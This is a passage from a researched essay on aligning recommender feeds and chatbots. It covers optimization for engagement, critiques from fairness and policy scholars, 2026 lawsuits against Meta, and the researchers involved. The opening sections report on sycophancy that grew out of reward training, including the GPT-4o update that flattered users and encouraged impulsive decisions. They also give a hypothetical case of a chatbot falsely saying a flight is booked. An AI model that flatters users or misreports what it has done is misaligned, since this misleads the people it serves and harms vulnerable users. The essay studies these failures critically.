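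Training can increase agreement with users even when agreement earns a lower average reward than correction. Suppose every correction earns 1, while 90% of agreeing replies earn 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, earn 3. If 30% of replies agree with the user before training, weak training (β = 0.5) reduces that share to 26%, but stronger training (β = 2) raises it to 71% because it favors the charming replies much more heavily. A company could therefore see flattery fall in a test with weak training, then rise when it trained harder.

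In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that learned rewards often favoured agreement, and that this predicted the direction in which the model's behaviour changed. They propose subtracting from the reward the smallest penalty for agreement that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. This doesn't remove sycophancy that the model already had, and the company has to detect agreement with a false belief to penalize it. Designers who wanted to protect "community well-being" in a feed had the same measurement problem.

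### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals, much like the weighted sum used to rank a feed. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. Its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but users in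 a small randomized trial liked it, and the company released it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that more than ratings influenced the update. OpenAI had made several versions and tested the best few on users. Four employees said users preferred the winning version and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, how often users returned had become an important measure of success at the company.

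The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that if a company keeps whichever version of a chatbot brings people back, it is optimizing for return visits, even if nothing in the chatbot's training rewards them. Krueger and colleagues had studied this kind of selection in their simulated news service.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that ratings and user trials failed to catch the flattery, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused it, because the company changed several things at once and has published no test that removes only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. The version it restored was also sycophantic, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged.

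Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot was to blame, but they are the kind of rare, severe harm that an average over all users would hide. OpenAI released a less flattering model, GPT-5, in August 2025. Some users complained that it was cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that it wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Facebook's managers had faced a similar choice in 2020, when a change that reduced false content threatened their engagement measure.

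### Flattery, approval and dependence

The best evidence that people reward flattery comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). Eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That seems to mean percentage points, since the human rate was zero in one of the three sets of questions. That set used Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with those people 51% of the time.

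In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. Afterwards they answered questions on a seven-point scale:

| Effect of the flattering chatbot | Difference in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.04 | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −10% |

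Participants also rated the flattering chatbot's replies about 9% higher and said they were more likely to return to it, though nobody measured whether they did. The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so people may have been avoiding criticism more than seeking praise. Even so, they preferred the chatbot that left them less willing to make up, and the other person in the quarrel did not get to rate the replies.

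Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They searched for conversations that might distort users' beliefs or lead users to hand over decisions about their own values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had serious potential to distort someone's view of reality. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more approval than average. But approval was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words and showed signs of regret, which fits the distinction between impulsive and considered judgment. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false.

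The same study gives some reason to doubt that training on approval must make a chatbot worse. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and used Anthropic's reward model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose among them. This made worrying replies neither much more nor much less common. Users' raw ratings would have favoured the worrying replies, so other training signals may offset users' preference for them, as OpenAI's main signal apparently did before April 2025.

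In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, some users wanted the chatbot's validation and defended it as similar to what a psychotherapist offers.

Evidence on dependence is weaker. OpenAI and MIT assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for a month. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being. In both studies, lonely people may simply have used chatbots more. Comparing people who chose how to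 use a product can get even the direction of an effect wrong, as Milli and colleagues found with people who chose different settings on Twitter.

### Writing content and selecting it

A recommender can only show posts that somebody has written. It influences people partly through creators, who learn what the ranking rewards, and it can spread an angry post to millions. A chatbot writes a new reply for one person, so it can tell a lie that nobody has told before, such as telling a user that a particular flight is booked when it isn't. Outsiders can't easily audit that reply because no other user sees it.

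Language models also start out with a lot of knowledge about people, which a ranking formula lacks. This makes manipulation easier to learn, but it also provides remedies. OpenAI reduced much of the flattery within days by rewriting the instructions that GPT-4o received with every conversation. A conventional ranking formula can't be corrected this way because it can't follow written instructions.

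These differences limit how much findings about one system apply to the other. Lowering the weight of replies on X doesn't help with a chatbot, and fair exposure for creators has no direct counterpart in a private conversation. But both systems have an incentive to please whoever supplies the feedback.

### How much carried over from recommenders

The general prediction has held up. Companies optimized chatbots for people's reactions, and at least one released a product that pleased users in tests but worked against their interests. Only simulations support Russell's narrower prediction that a system would change people to make them easier to satisfy. Flattery could be foreseen without studying recommenders. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher warned of "sycophant models" in 2021 and that Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022.

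Fewer methods carried over from recommender research. Williams and colleagues cite the recommender simulations by Carroll, Krueger, and Kasirzadeh and Evans as forerunners, and they used the same basic design, simulating users with known weaknesses. But their training method came from work on language models. They didn't try the penalties for preference shifts or the path-specific objectives developed with recommenders in mind, and doubted that these would suffice without unrealistic assumptions. No one has yet shown that the same remedy works in both kinds of system. Such a result would have been the best evidence for Vendrov and Nixon's case.

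Some borrowing between recommenders and language models has been less expected. *KARMA* (2026) trains a language model with a reward that predicts social media engagement, in the hope of teaching it tact, and so takes the suspect objective itself from recommenders. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) uses natural language to control recommenders, much as Vendrov and Nixon had imagined, though they had predicted that recommenders would help language models rather than the reverse.

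Several people also moved from recommenders to chatbots. Carroll and Anca Dragan worked on both the 2022 recommender simulation and the 2024 chatbot experiment. Steven Adler, a co-author of *What are you optimizing for?*, went on to OpenAI, where he saw users of the companion app Replika become distressed when it began charging for erotic messages. Carroll's work is the clearest sign that studying recommenders was useful preparation, because he tested a question about feeds on chatbots before the GPT-4o update made it urgent.

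## Arguments that recommender harms are not a technical alignment problem

One commenter told Vendrov and Nixon in 2019 that aligning recommenders was a political problem, not a research problem. Many scholars of law, economics and society would agree, though they differ on what the real problem is. Several of them have done technical work on feeds and consider such work useful but insufficient.

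### The objective may suit the company

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School argues that Google, and later Facebook, invented a new kind of business that records what people do online, uses the record to predict what they will do next, and sells the predictions to advertisers. In her account, the companies eventually start steering people's behaviour as well, because that is the surest way to predict it.

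Russell also describes software that steers people to make them more predictable, but he thinks this happens because its makers gave it the wrong objective. Zuboff thinks the software does what its makers wanted. If she is right, the company does not need researchers to design a better objective.

*The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019), by the antitrust scholar Dina Srinivasan, argues that market power also shaped how Facebook treated its users. While Facebook had serious rivals, it promised not to track people around the web and backed down when users protested. It began tracking them for advertising after the rivals had faded, when unhappy users had nowhere else to find their friends.

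*A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, by the computer scientist Edelson, makes a milder version of the argument. Edelson compares feeds to cars, which manufacturers build for different purposes, and notes that the safest design isn't always the most profitable. She still wants more research on how to make feeds safer.

But companies do sometimes misread their users by accident. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform that tries only to make its users happy can still make them worse off. Some of CHAI's altered feeds also seem to have reduced polarization without reducing the time people spent on X. If so, greed doesn't explain why X hadn't already made similar changes.

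Greed, or at least commercial caution, explains other cases better. In 2020 Facebook's engineers had a change that reduced false content, but Zuckerberg would not extend it if it reduced engagement by much. The company understood the tradeoffs it was making. A Meta presentation from May of that year, which became evidence in a New Mexico trial, traced how fewer notifications led to fewer sessions and less time on Instagram.

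The evidence for market power is more mixed. In August 2026 Meta settled a lawsuit by most American states and agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18. The California Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) that the limit will drop to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. Meta evidently fears losing teenagers to TikTok and YouTube, so breaking it up might only add more competitors for their time. Competition would help most if users could take their contacts with them when they switch platforms.

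Alignment researchers could accept all this and call the company the misaligned system, since recommender alignment includes the goals of society. That use of "misaligned" is reasonable, but it concedes most of Zuboff's point, because retraining a company's ranking model can't correct the company. Her argument is right about improvements that a company knows of and rejects, but it has little bearing on improvements that nobody has found yet.

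### Whose values a recommender should serve

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the technical question of how to align a machine can't be separated from the moral question of what to align it with. A machine might follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, and these can differ. People also disagree about morality, and Gabriel doesn't think designers may simply impose the moral theory they believe. He looks for principles that people could accept as fair despite their disagreements. Such principles might come from beliefs that many cultures share, from the rules people would choose if they didn't know their place in society, or from some kind of vote that combines everyone's views.

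Gabriel also warns that the choice of method affects which values a machine can express. In a weighted sum, for example, enough engagement can outweigh any harm. With the weights X published in August 2026, a 0.1% chance that the viewer will report a post lowers its score by 0.234, and a 4.7% chance of a reply offsets that. Someone who thinks people have a right not to face certain abuse, however entertaining others find it, would need a rule that no amount of engagement can override. Platforms have such rules, but they apply them in moderation, before ranking begins.

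Critics from fairness research put more weight on power. Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher at Stanford, wrote in *Nature* in 2020 that people should ask how an AI system shifts power instead of whether it is good or fair. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned that year that consulting the public can become a way to get free labour and approval for a design that the participants can't change. The 2022 synthesis of values for recommenders did poorly by that standard, because it consulted about 40 experts and left the final trade-offs to negotiation inside the company.

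Someone has to decide whose approval counts, even in a ranking designed to settle conflict. Diverse Approval, one of the algorithms that CHAI's project tested, requires a post to appeal to both the average Democrat and the average Republican. A post about the mistreatment of a small religious group might matter a great deal to its members but interest neither the average Democrat nor the average Republican, in which case the algorithm would reject it. Requiring the group's approval as well would give it a veto over everyone else's posts without getting its own posts through.

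The best reply is that a formula at least puts the choice in writing. Anyone who reads the rule for Diverse Approval can see which two groups have a veto, and can object. Facebook also made a value judgment when it gave a significant comment 30 times as many points as a like, but the public learned of it only through a leak. Formal work can also show which compromises are possible, such as a feed that makes things better for a minority while making them only slightly worse for the majority.

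The critics are right that data about preferences can't determine whose preferences should count. Researchers still have reason to measure preferences, and Gabriel never suggested otherwise. But publishing a formula doesn't give anyone the power to change it, so Kalluri's question about how AI shifts power remains open on every large platform.

### What a model leaves out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) criticized fairness research from within, at the conference now called FAccT. They argued that software can't be fair or unfair apart from the social setting in which people use it, and that researchers who treat fairness as a property of the software make an "abstraction error". They described five forms of it, which they called traps. Each has a counterpart in work on feeds:

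| Trap | The mistake | An example from feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that matters | Modelling one user and one recommender, without the politicians who write for the ranking |
| Portability | Moving a solution to a setting it doesn't suit | Applying findings from Twitter to short videos |
| Formalism | Replacing a disputed social idea with a formula | Calling a playlist fair because it mixes stars with unknown artists, although all of them are men |
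| Ripple effect | Missing how people respond to the technology | Rewarding comments, after which parties attack each other more |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the remedy must be technical | Improving what a child sees at 2 a.m. instead of letting her sleep |

Two years later, a group based mainly at Berkeley applied the list to safety research as well. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compares three fields, each organised around the danger its researchers fear most: extinction in safety research, inequality in fairness research, and accidents in the design of robots that work near people. One of the five co-authors, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, was at CHAI.

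They find faults in all three fields. Fairness researchers may treat lending and pretrial detention as the same statistical problem. Safety researchers consider indirect effects, but in a "narrowly formal manner". Technical researchers who study self-driving cars, for example, add the cars' effects on traffic to their models without asking whether such cars should dominate transport. Simulations of preference shifts have a similar gap, since researchers use them to study how a recommender should influence its users but take for granted that one company chooses what those users see.

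Andrus and colleagues also single out a model that Russell and Hadfield-Menell helped to develop, in which a machine learns a person's goals by playing a cooperative game with them. Researchers can interpret the mathematics as a way of designing incentives or as an interface between a user and a robot. The difference matters on a platform, where the user, the company and the advertisers could each claim that their goals are the ones the machine should learn.

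As a remedy, Andrus and colleagues suggest considering the traps in reverse order. Designers would ask first whether a technical solution is worth building, then how it would change its surroundings, whether mathematics can express what they want, whether their tools suit the setting, and finally whether they have included everyone involved. Graduate students would learn this in clinics like those in law and medical schools, working with clients over long periods under a professor's supervision.

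Every analysis, technical or sociological, leaves something out, so an omission is a serious objection only if including the missing part would change the answer. Technical researchers have sometimes checked whether it would. *Clickbait vs. Quality* added creators to a model of ranking and showed that engagement ranking could serve users worse than random recommendations. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about the harm omissions can cause. Andrus and colleagues accept that technical work will always rely on abstraction, and Sarah Dean, one of those colleagues, later developed the model of preference dynamics with Jamie Morgenstern.

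The list of traps is a useful checklist, but researchers can't use it to decide when to stop adding things to a model. For feeds, the ripple effect is the trap that nobody has avoided, because the field experiments never changed everyone's feed at once.

### Demand, creators and design

Some researchers think ranking gets too much of the blame. Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips argued in *Right-Wing YouTube* that far-right videos found an audience because many people already wanted them and YouTube made them cheap to produce. On this account, the recommender mostly connected that audience with the people making the videos. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter gives this idea some support. The share of hostile posts in chronological feeds was nearly three-quarters of the share in ranked feeds, and the chronological posts came from accounts that users had chosen to follow, although earlier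 rankings may have influenced those choices.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan distinguishes three ways a post can spread: to the author's followers, from person to person through reshares, or to users chosen by an algorithm. Real platforms combine all three. When posts spread mainly through reshares, a button that makes resharing easy can matter as much as a ranking weight. He has also argued that TikTok owes its success less to a superior algorithm than to its design, which shows one video at a time so that every swipe gives the system information about that video.

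The most direct challenge comes from a simulation in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) of a network of 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile drawn from an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users wrote posts about news headlines, reposted and followed one another. By the end, about 92% of follows stayed within one political camp. The top tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and strong partisans had slightly more followers than moderates. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems may come from how people share and follow, and that changing an algorithm won't be enough.

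They describe the basic version as having no recommendation algorithm, which isn't quite right. Half of each ten-post timeline came from strangers, and the simulation favoured strangers' posts that had many reposts. The chronological version showed strangers' posts newest first instead, and another version chose them for empathy and reasoning:

| | Basic version | Chronological | Favouring empathy and reasoning |
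|---|---|---|---|
| Follows within one camp | 92% | no improvement | 87% |
| Inequality of followers (Gini index) | 0.83 | 0.51 | slightly higher |
| Followers of the most popular user | 203 | 56 | 168 |
| Link between partisanship and followers | weak (0.11) | stronger | much weaker |

Political sorting therefore arose without engagement ranking, but much of the inequality depended on it, since the most popular user lost nearly three-quarters of their followers when the ranking was removed. The study also measured who followed whom, not how users felt about the other party, so it provides little evidence about affective polarization. Larooij and Törnberg treat their results as the most that such changes could achieve, but their changes to the ranking affected only the five posts from strangers, and a platform could rerank all ten posts.

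Ranking played a larger part in another simulation. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), by a team that included Meta researchers, tested three ways of getting 13,835 simulated users to engage with verified news. Moving news to the top of the feed had a bigger effect than adding more news or having celebrities vouch for it. The team compared its result for adding news with an experiment on people, which showed an effect in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. Both simulations depend on language models behaving like people, and a model told to play a Republican may follow other Republicans more faithfully than a real Republican would.

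People's demand for a post doesn't show that they are glad to have seen it, as the example of the party guest and the potato chips illustrates. If companies choose interface designs by the same measures as rankings, then interface design isn't a competing explanation. A team that keeps autoplay because it increases viewing time is also optimizing for engagement. The demand-side argument does refute the idea that correcting the ranking formula would fix social media, but it is much weaker against the broader claim that companies judge everything they build by the wrong measure.

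### Every feed needs an order

A platform that abolished its recommendation algorithm would still have to put some posts above others. In AI as Normal Technology's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?*, Narayanan writes that recommendation algorithms inevitably amplify some speech and suppress other speech. Chronological order also favours some accounts, namely those that post often. If someone follows 50 accounts, and 49 post once a day while one posts 40 times, that one account fills 45% of the feed.

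A feed can rank posts without a stated objective, so alignment researchers go a little too far when they conclude, as they often do, that somebody must state one. Newest-first order is a rule that doesn't maximize anything, so it can't push a bad proxy to an extreme. People may also accept it, as they accept a queue, because it is simple and they can check that nobody has cheated. Somebody still has to choose the rule and answer for it, whoever owns the platform. Newest-first also stops being practical once a platform recommends posts from strangers, because the newest post in the world is almost never worth reading.

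### Lawsuits over addictive design

The critics' remedies would each change something that a better objective can't:

| Remedy | What it could change | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Who pays for the harm, and what the public learns from internal documents | What the ranking should aim for |
| Regulation | Whether a careful company loses users to a careless one | Which rules would help |
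| Choice of feeds | Who sets the objective | What happens to people who keep the default, or whom others' feeds harm |
| Public ownership | Whether the service has to sell attention | Whose values it serves |

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a young woman known as K.G.M., who said their apps had harmed her as a child. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) explains that her lawyers targeted infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters rather than users' posts. They did so because Section 230, a federal law, largely protects platforms from liability for what users publish. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta is appealing.

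Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that the lawyers relabelled editorial decisions as design defects, and that experts dispute the science of social media addiction. The first objection has some merit, since an endless feed of dull posts wouldn't hook anyone. The verdict is also weak evidence about engagement ranking, because the case separated the apps' design from the content the ranking selected.

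On 6 August, a New Mexico judge found that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treating young people, on top of a jury's $375 million penalty. But he refused to order any change to the recommendation algorithms, calling the state's proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable" (PPC Land, *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*, 2026). He also thought that such orders would probably violate Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech. A federal judge in California had ruled a day earlier that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech, so higher courts will probably have to settle the matter.

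The best argument for technical work is that a court can't enforce an order to make a feed less harmful unless someone can say what to measure and what level is acceptable. Researchers on recommender alignment have been trying to work that out. Even a good measure wouldn't remove the constitutional objection.

The judge ordered measurable restrictions. Meta must hide like counts from New Mexico users under 18 by default, silence most of their notifications at night and during school, and cap their use of the two apps at 90 hours a month. According to Lubin's *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (2026), the most active 1% of the state's teenagers spent over 30 hours a week on the apps, or about 130 hours a month. The cap would cut those teenagers' use by at least 30%. It limits the damage from a bad objective without requiring a better one, much as stopping the machine early does in Zhuang and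 Hadfield-Menell's model. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* notes that nobody knows how well the measures will work, and Meta has said it will appeal.

Lubin, an expert witness for the state, argues that studies of average users miss the worst harm, which falls on the heaviest users. The field experiments on feeds couldn't rule this out. The judge also accepted, over the objections of Meta's expert, an analysis that attributed 21% of mental health concerns among the state's 11- to 17-year-olds to social media. But that figure covers all exposure to social media, so it doesn't show how much a different ranking would have helped.

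The settlement with the states came three weeks later. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion, though OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports that about $5 billion of this depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar deals. Over ten years, the full sum is about 0.7% of Meta's advertising revenue at its mid-2026 rate. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge approved the agreement. Besides the time limit, the agreement includes a block on use at night, an independent auditor and the option of an unpersonalized feed for users under 18. Teenagers will see prompts about turning off autoplay and personalized feeds, according to GBH's *Meta settlement brings Mass. up to $516M, new limits for teens* (2026), so both features stay on for anyone who ignores the prompts.

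*Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Snap, Meta, TikTok and YouTube all settled with two teenagers before a Los Angeles jury could decide their cases. Thousands of similar lawsuits remain. Carolina Rossini, a law professor whom Bansal interviewed, points out that settlements set no legal precedent and warns against mistaking them for "systemic accountability".

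### Regulation, choice and public ownership

The New Mexico judge was reluctant to ban infinite scroll and autoplay at one company when all its rivals use them, and said such rules were a matter for legislatures. Platformer likewise argues that Congress, not the companies, should decide about night-time notifications. A law that covers every platform removes the competitive disadvantage of being first to restrict such features, which improving one company's objective cannot do.

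European and Australian authorities have gone further than American ones. In July 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram break the Digital Services Act through addictive design, including their recommender systems, infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. Meta could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Australia has barred under-16s from major platforms since December 2025, and France approved a ban for under-15s in July 2026. These age bans don't change the feeds that adults see. The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* opposes heavy regulation of feeds because such regulation could give governments control over what people read. This is a stronger argument against rules about which views to promote than against limits on notifications.

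Letting people choose their feeds avoids that danger, because users, or organisations they trust, set the objective. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and Bluesky lets anyone build a feed for others to use. But so few people change these settings that whoever sets the default still decides for nearly everyone. People who enjoy hostile posts can also choose to see more of them, and the targets of those posts have no say in that choice.

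Public ownership is the most direct response to Zuboff's argument. In 2020, Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar, proposed that governments tax targeted advertising to fund social networks run in the public interest, as many countries fund public broadcasting. No such network is nearly as large as Facebook, so there is little evidence on whether people would use one. The BBC has no shareholders, yet it still had to research what its audience needed before it could say what its recommenders should promote. A state-owned feed would also make the R Street Institute's worry about government control much more serious.

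Many critics want to combine these remedies with technical work. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center supports recommenders that optimize for fairness, well-being and accuracy, but expects difficult trade-offs and unforeseen consequences. It also calls for government regulation and outside access to data. Narayanan, who has spent years explaining how ranking works, gave expert evidence in the New Mexico case.

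## Who took part, and why the subject drew both groups

In February 2021, Andrus and colleagues wrote that safety and fairness research overlapped in substance, but that people in the two fields hardly engaged with each other's work. A year later, McKane Andrus co-wrote the synthesis of values for recommenders with specialists from both fields. Much of the joint work on feeds depended on a few people like Andrus, who worked in both fields or came from outside them.

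### Six careers

Smitha Milli belonged to both groups before the work on feeds began. According to the Foresight Institute's profile of her, her doctoral supervisors at Berkeley were Anca Dragan, who helped to lead CHAI, and Moritz Hardt. Hardt co-founded the workshop that grew into the fairness conference FAccT, according to the Simons Foundation's profile of him. In January 2019, CHAI (2019) announced that Milli had presented two papers at FAccT, both written with Dragan. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Hardt as a co-author of one of them, which is about people who change their behaviour to satisfy a classifier. Vendrov and Nixon's post on aligning recommenders came out three months later.

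Milli's later funding came largely from the safety side. Open Philanthropy, long a major funder of AI safety research, gave Milli a doctoral fellowship (Yale FDS's profile of Smitha Milli) and then paid for a research post at Cornell Tech (the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile of Smitha Milli). Milli went on to work at Meta on "pluralistic alignment", which means making AI systems serve people who disagree with each other.

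Hardt came from fairness research and had close ties to industry. On his page, he discloses research gifts from Twitter in 2019 and 2020, and a consulting agreement with the company for 20% of his time from 2019 to 2021.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell came from safety research. His Computer History Museum profile lists Russell and Dragan among his doctoral supervisors. He now runs MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, which names recommendation as one of the settings it studies.

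Jonathan Stray belonged to neither field. He says he previously worked in computer graphics at Adobe, as an editor at the Associated Press and as a data journalist at ProPublica. He was a fellow at the Partnership on AI before he joined CHAI as a visiting scholar in June 2021 (CHAI, 2021). At that point he was studying news feeds and was employed by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports research on threats to humanity's survival.

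McKane Andrus worked on fairness at the Partnership on AI and had presented research at CHAI, according to the Partnership's profile of him. He had also been an undergraduate researcher at CHAI and then a contractor for the AI Now Institute, according to his profile on The Org, a jobs site and therefore a weaker source. Kate Crawford, who had attacked fears of a machine takeover in the *New York Times*, co-founded AI Now.

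Michael Ekstrand studied fairness in recommenders at Boise State University and sat on FAccT's executive committee from 2020 to 2023, according to his Drexel University profile. He had no obvious connection to safety research. Of the six, he is the best example of an established fairness researcher who joined a project led from CHAI.

### Author lists and funders

| Project | Authors | Where they worked | Main fields |
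|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on values engineering, 2020 | 5 | Partnership on AI (2), Berkeley (1), undisclosed employer (2) | Alignment, machine learning, journalism |
| Twitter notifications, 2021 | 3 | Berkeley (2), Twitter (1) | Alignment, fairness, machine learning |
| Synthesis of values, 2022 | 21 | Universities (9), technology companies (6), non-profits (4), BBC (2) | Recommenders, law, journalism, psychology, alignment, fairness |
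| Twitter audit, 2023 | 6 | Berkeley (4), other universities (2) | Computer science, including alignment |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 2026 | 44 | Universities (at least 37), Google's Jigsaw (2), others | Political science, psychology, computer science |

Established fairness researchers are easy to find on only two of these author lists, those of the Twitter notifications paper and the synthesis. Even in the synthesis, Stray and colleagues don't name fairness when they describe their own expertise. They name AI alignment and seven more fields, which leaves fairness under "other fields".

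The collaborators also didn't stay together. Of the synthesis's 21 authors, only Stray and Hadfield-Menell are among the 44 on the Center for Human-Compatible AI's paper about the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Social scientists largely took the places fairness researchers might have filled. One was Christopher Bail, whose finding about opposing views Kasirzadeh and Evans had used as the rule for their simulated users.

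Judging by the employers listed, nobody on any of the five projects worked outside North America and Europe. No musicians' union, creators' group or organisation for the targets of online abuse appears on any list, although the synthesis counts content producers and non-users among the people whose values should matter. Nobody from Twitter or TikTok worked on the synthesis. Safety researchers from outside CHAI's circle and critics who reject the whole framing were also scarce. Some authors may have had experience that their affiliations don't show.

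Safety organisations and platforms supplied much of the money that these researchers disclose. Milli and colleagues report that CHAI funded the Twitter audit, for which Micah Carroll also had a government fellowship. Google's Jigsaw partly funded tests of two of the five algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Fairness research contributed a venue more than funds. In 2021 safety research had no independent conference, so a paper for both audiences could go to FAccT but had no obvious equivalent in safety research.

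### Why feeds and not another subject

Present harms made cooperation easier because researchers could work on a feed together without first agreeing about future AI. Writing from the time partly supports this. Vendrov and Nixon called the benefit for aligning artificial general intelligence their strongest argument, while the synthesis begins with today's recommenders, including job advertisements that may discriminate and effects on teenagers' well-being. Hadfield-Menell worked with both sets of authors.

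The harm feeds were already doing removed one reason for the two groups to stay apart, but it doesn't explain why safety researchers chose this subject. Court software and face classifiers were also harming people, with better evidence than anybody had for feeds, and most safety researchers left those systems to others. Vendrov and Nixon's main argument also didn't depend much on feeds doing harm.

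A shared interest in bad proxies explains more of why the subject drew both groups. Hadfield-Menell told the Future of Life Institute that "With AI systems, you often get what you can measure", and gave this as his reason for caring about existential safety (Future of Life Institute's profile of Dylan Hadfield-Menell). Milli and colleagues drew on Jacobs and Wallach's similar argument about unfair outcomes. At the Partnership on AI's 2020 workshop, Rachel Thomas, who directed a centre for data ethics, showed a slide on the gap between qualities people care about and the clicks a platform records. The Twitter notifications paper was on the workshop's reading list under "Alignment algorithms" and was presented at the fairness conference a few months later.

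This explanation also has a counterexample. The software that used patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs was a very clear case of a bad proxy, but it led to no comparable joint effort. The difference may be that a feed, unlike a model that scores a patient once, acts on people repeatedly and learns from their reactions, which is closer to what safety researchers fear from advanced AI. Many fairness researchers would also see the proxy as a symptom and ask who had the power to choose it.

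The papers offer little evidence that safety and fairness researchers came together because they needed each other's methods. In the synthesis, Stray and colleagues say that recommenders call for technical knowledge together with social science, ethics, law and other fields. If that need had brought the two groups together, their papers should show specialists dividing the work between them. The notifications paper comes closest, but Milli had training from both sides. The Twitter audit used a method typical of fairness research, and its contribution statement credits Milli with the idea and Milli and Carroll with the method, so the team apparently saw no need to recruit another fairness specialist.

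Ideas also passed from safety to fairness research. Jamie Morgenstern, who had published widely on fairness, worked with Sarah Dean on a model of how recommendations change preferences, a question CHAI had helped make prominent. Methods spread between the fields mostly because individual researchers learned them. When Stray's team needed expertise that safety researchers lacked, it turned mainly to people who study political attitudes.

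Shared workplaces best explain who wrote with whom. Dragan and Hardt supervised the same student at Berkeley. Stray went from the Partnership on AI to CHAI, and Andrus had connections to both. Stray and Steven Adler of the Partnership wrote their 2020 paper with Hadfield-Menell, who was then at Berkeley. The timing is consistent with this, since Milli, Dragan and Hardt were already writing together before Vendrov and Nixon published their post.

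This explanation would be weaker if similar work had arisen just as readily among people with no link to either place, and there is now some sign that it has. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users of X, and "value alignment" is one of its keywords. Its nine authors worked at MIT, Michigan, Johns Hopkins, Stanford and Yale. They weren't completely separate from the earlier network, because one of them, Michael Bernstein, also co-wrote the paper on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. But by 2026, researchers didn't need to be at Berkeley to ask whether a feed was aligned. Sharing a building also doesn't explain why the collaborators chose this subject, since Dragan and Hardt's first joint paper with Milli wasn't about feeds.

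The platforms offered data, money and jobs, which mattered a great deal for the Twitter papers. All three authors worked for the company in some capacity, and they could hardly have studied millions of users otherwise. None of them wrote that this was why they chose the subject, but few people would, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

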